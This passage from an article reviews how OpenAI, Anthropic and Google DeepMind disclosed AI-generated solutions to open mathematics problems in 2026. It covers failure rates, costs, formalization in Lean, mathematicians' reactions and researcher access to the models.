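| Formalize the proofs | Included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, by Leech and colleagues' count on 10 October, and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Did not do so, according to Wilton |
| Report the failures | Said it had given the model about 4,000 problems |
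| Fund human understanding | Promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI did best on formalization, and its figure for the number of problems was an improvement on August. If it gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation, as Hermes reports, that also fits AGMAI's wish for an existing nonprofit to distribute the money. The release partly contradicts a commenter on Woit's post, who had predicted that the labs would mostly ignore requests for transparency because mathematicians had no leverage over them.

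The disclosures are weakest on prompts and reasoning. In August OpenAI published an account of the model's thinking for all ten results. In October it again published ten accounts, but they covered fewer than 3% of the groups. If almost every result came from a single prompt, OpenAI could easily have published the remaining prompts, which would also have been the simplest evidence for its claim that the model had hardly any help.

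OpenAI's use of its own repository is a less serious fault, at least in the short term, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of files. Leech and colleagues could see from the history that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October. But the owner of a GitHub repository can rewrite its history or delete the repository, and AGMAI wanted mathematicians to have a permanent record.

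### Why the failures matter

If each group of results answers one problem, the model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000, or roughly 9%. That rate is remarkable for open problems attempted mostly with a single prompt, but it is only an estimate. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have solved the problem completely in 63% of the groups and settled special cases in another 27%. Counting only complete solutions leaves about 234, or closer to 6%. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI said the result about the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, so it should not count as a success for a single prompt.

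Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The October problems may have been harder, or OpenAI may have spent more computing time on each of the earlier ones, but the model had presumably not become worse at mathematics. Nobody can tell without knowing how the company chose both sets, so AGMAI asks how labs chose their problems as well as the number of failures.

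Failures also raise the cost of a result. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly guess would cost between $100 and $1,000. But the model attempted nearly 11 problems for every group of results it produced. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours and cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A university planning to use such a model would need the estimate that includes failures.

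The number of attempts also affects how much to trust a proof that nobody has checked. Suppose a lab's own review mistakenly accepts one in every hundred failed attempts. A lab with ten failures would probably publish no wrong proofs, while one with about 3,600 would publish around 36, nearly a tenth of a release this size. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this danger, but more than half of the October results did not have a complete one at first. OpenAI warned in its notes on the repository, which Fortnow quotes, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Readers also can't check most of the results with a short calculation, as they could for the Jacobian conjecture, because only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples.

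Doctoral students could use the information too. AGMAI asks labs only how many problems their models failed to solve, but a student choosing a thesis topic would also like to know which ones. Naming them would show roughly where a model's abilities end, and Tao complains that companies keep this to themselves. But rival labs would also learn what to try next. A lab could limit this drawback by publishing its success rate for each branch of mathematics instead.

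### How mathematicians reacted

Two days after the release, editors at the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short reactions, signed by name but without a university or job title. In the collection, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought of the result about zeta as "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, a professor at Rutgers, had written on X that a human who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked," according to TechSpot.

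Roman Sauer was stunned for a more personal reason. His favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. The trick and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do. He thinks their role will keep shrinking if they retreat to whatever AI can't yet do.

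Friends sent Xiaolei Wu OpenAI's list, which contained almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT, and had expected this to happen about a year later. He wrote that some people were still claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not very important, but that he had "already passed that stage."

Henry Wilton cared about more than a dozen problems on the list and was much angrier. He expects that mathematicians will need months to check and digest the proofs. He says open problems give the profession structure and long-term goals, and compares the release to a tsunami that nobody had time to prepare for. He also criticizes OpenAI for naming no authors, avoiding journals and withholding its failure rates. His complaint about how OpenAI chose the problems is stronger than the one about failure rates, which is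 only partly right because OpenAI did say how many problems it had attempted.

Henry Bradford worries most about whether bright young people will still have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Nicholas Williams said the field had learned many new facts, but felt sad for people who like solving problems. The Association for Human Mathematics, in the statement that Tao reposted, denied that the release "advances our subject" and accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research".

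That accusation goes too far, because OpenAI followed several of AGMAI's recommendations. But people who admired the theorems and people who resented the release were often judging different things. Better disclosure could have answered some of Wilton's questions, but it would not have satisfied Williams, who minds that a machine solved the problems.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI attracted most of the criticism, but Anthropic and Google had also reported mathematical advances (Axios, *AI is changing math*, September 2026). AGMAI addressed its recommendations to any lab whose models are likely to significantly affect mathematics.

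Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a named human behind it, but it belongs under AGMAI's second procedure because nobody yet understands it from beginning to end. It does extremely well on formalization but badly on readability, at least until Alpöge writes it up properly.

In September a commenter on Woit's post had complained that Alpöge gave no prompts, transcripts or explanation for several earlier results he obtained with Claude, including the Jacobian counterexample. Anyone can check the counterexample, but the prompts might have shown how he and the model found it. The note on the Riemann hypothesis was more informative, because it described the strategy and identified the idea Claude had contributed.

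Google DeepMind, by contrast, posted written papers on Cohen–Lenstra before the Lean code. If Pagano fully understands both papers, AGMAI's first procedure applies, and DeepMind only has to follow the ordinary customs for a human author. AGMAI's requests for prompts, costs and failures apply only to results that nobody understands.

This exception leaves a gap in the recommendations, because a lab could run a model on thousands of problems, ask a mathematician to learn one of the resulting proofs, and publish it without mentioning the rest. Woit's proposal has no such exception and applies whenever somebody uses AI agents. The Leiden Declaration would also require authors to disclose their tools, but not their failed attempts. The six papers that Google's Cogentic system reportedly wrote without human help fall under the second procedure unless a mathematician has since come to understand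 them.

### Access to the models

AGMAI's recommendations end with comments on access to models. According to Capucci, AGMAI says that solving problems on internal models does mathematicians serious harm, and that labs would help more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. With access, mathematicians could also ask the model to explain a confusing step and test whether one prompt was really enough to solve a problem.

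OpenAI already had a program to give researchers free access to its public models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), published on 29 July, offered free use of the most advanced of these to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers. By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people. It put new applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery for the first 10,000 places.

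On 16 November OpenAI raised the total to 200,000 researchers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants, each giving the recipient and up to two collaborators free access to ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI says that by default it won't train its models on data shared through the program, which should reassure some people who worry about what happened to Buckmaster's and Thom's private sessions. The company planned to award the new grants to eligible applicants in the order they applied. This is simpler than a lottery, but it favors people who hear about the program early.

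The program is generous, but it falls short of what AGMAI wants. Mathematicians share the places with researchers in every other science, and ChatGPT Plus gives them less computing power than the Pro subscription that OpenAI uses to measure its October results. The program also doesn't include unreleased models. OpenAI said on 6 October that it was working to release the model behind those results responsibly, and gave this as a reason to keep testing internal models on mathematics.

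Releasing that model would make a large difference to ordinary researchers. Few universities could pay for a computation like the Navier–Stokes one, but the average October result needed far less computing. Even at around 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per success, a doctoral student could use the same model to work on their thesis problem, and so could anyone else who knew the problem.
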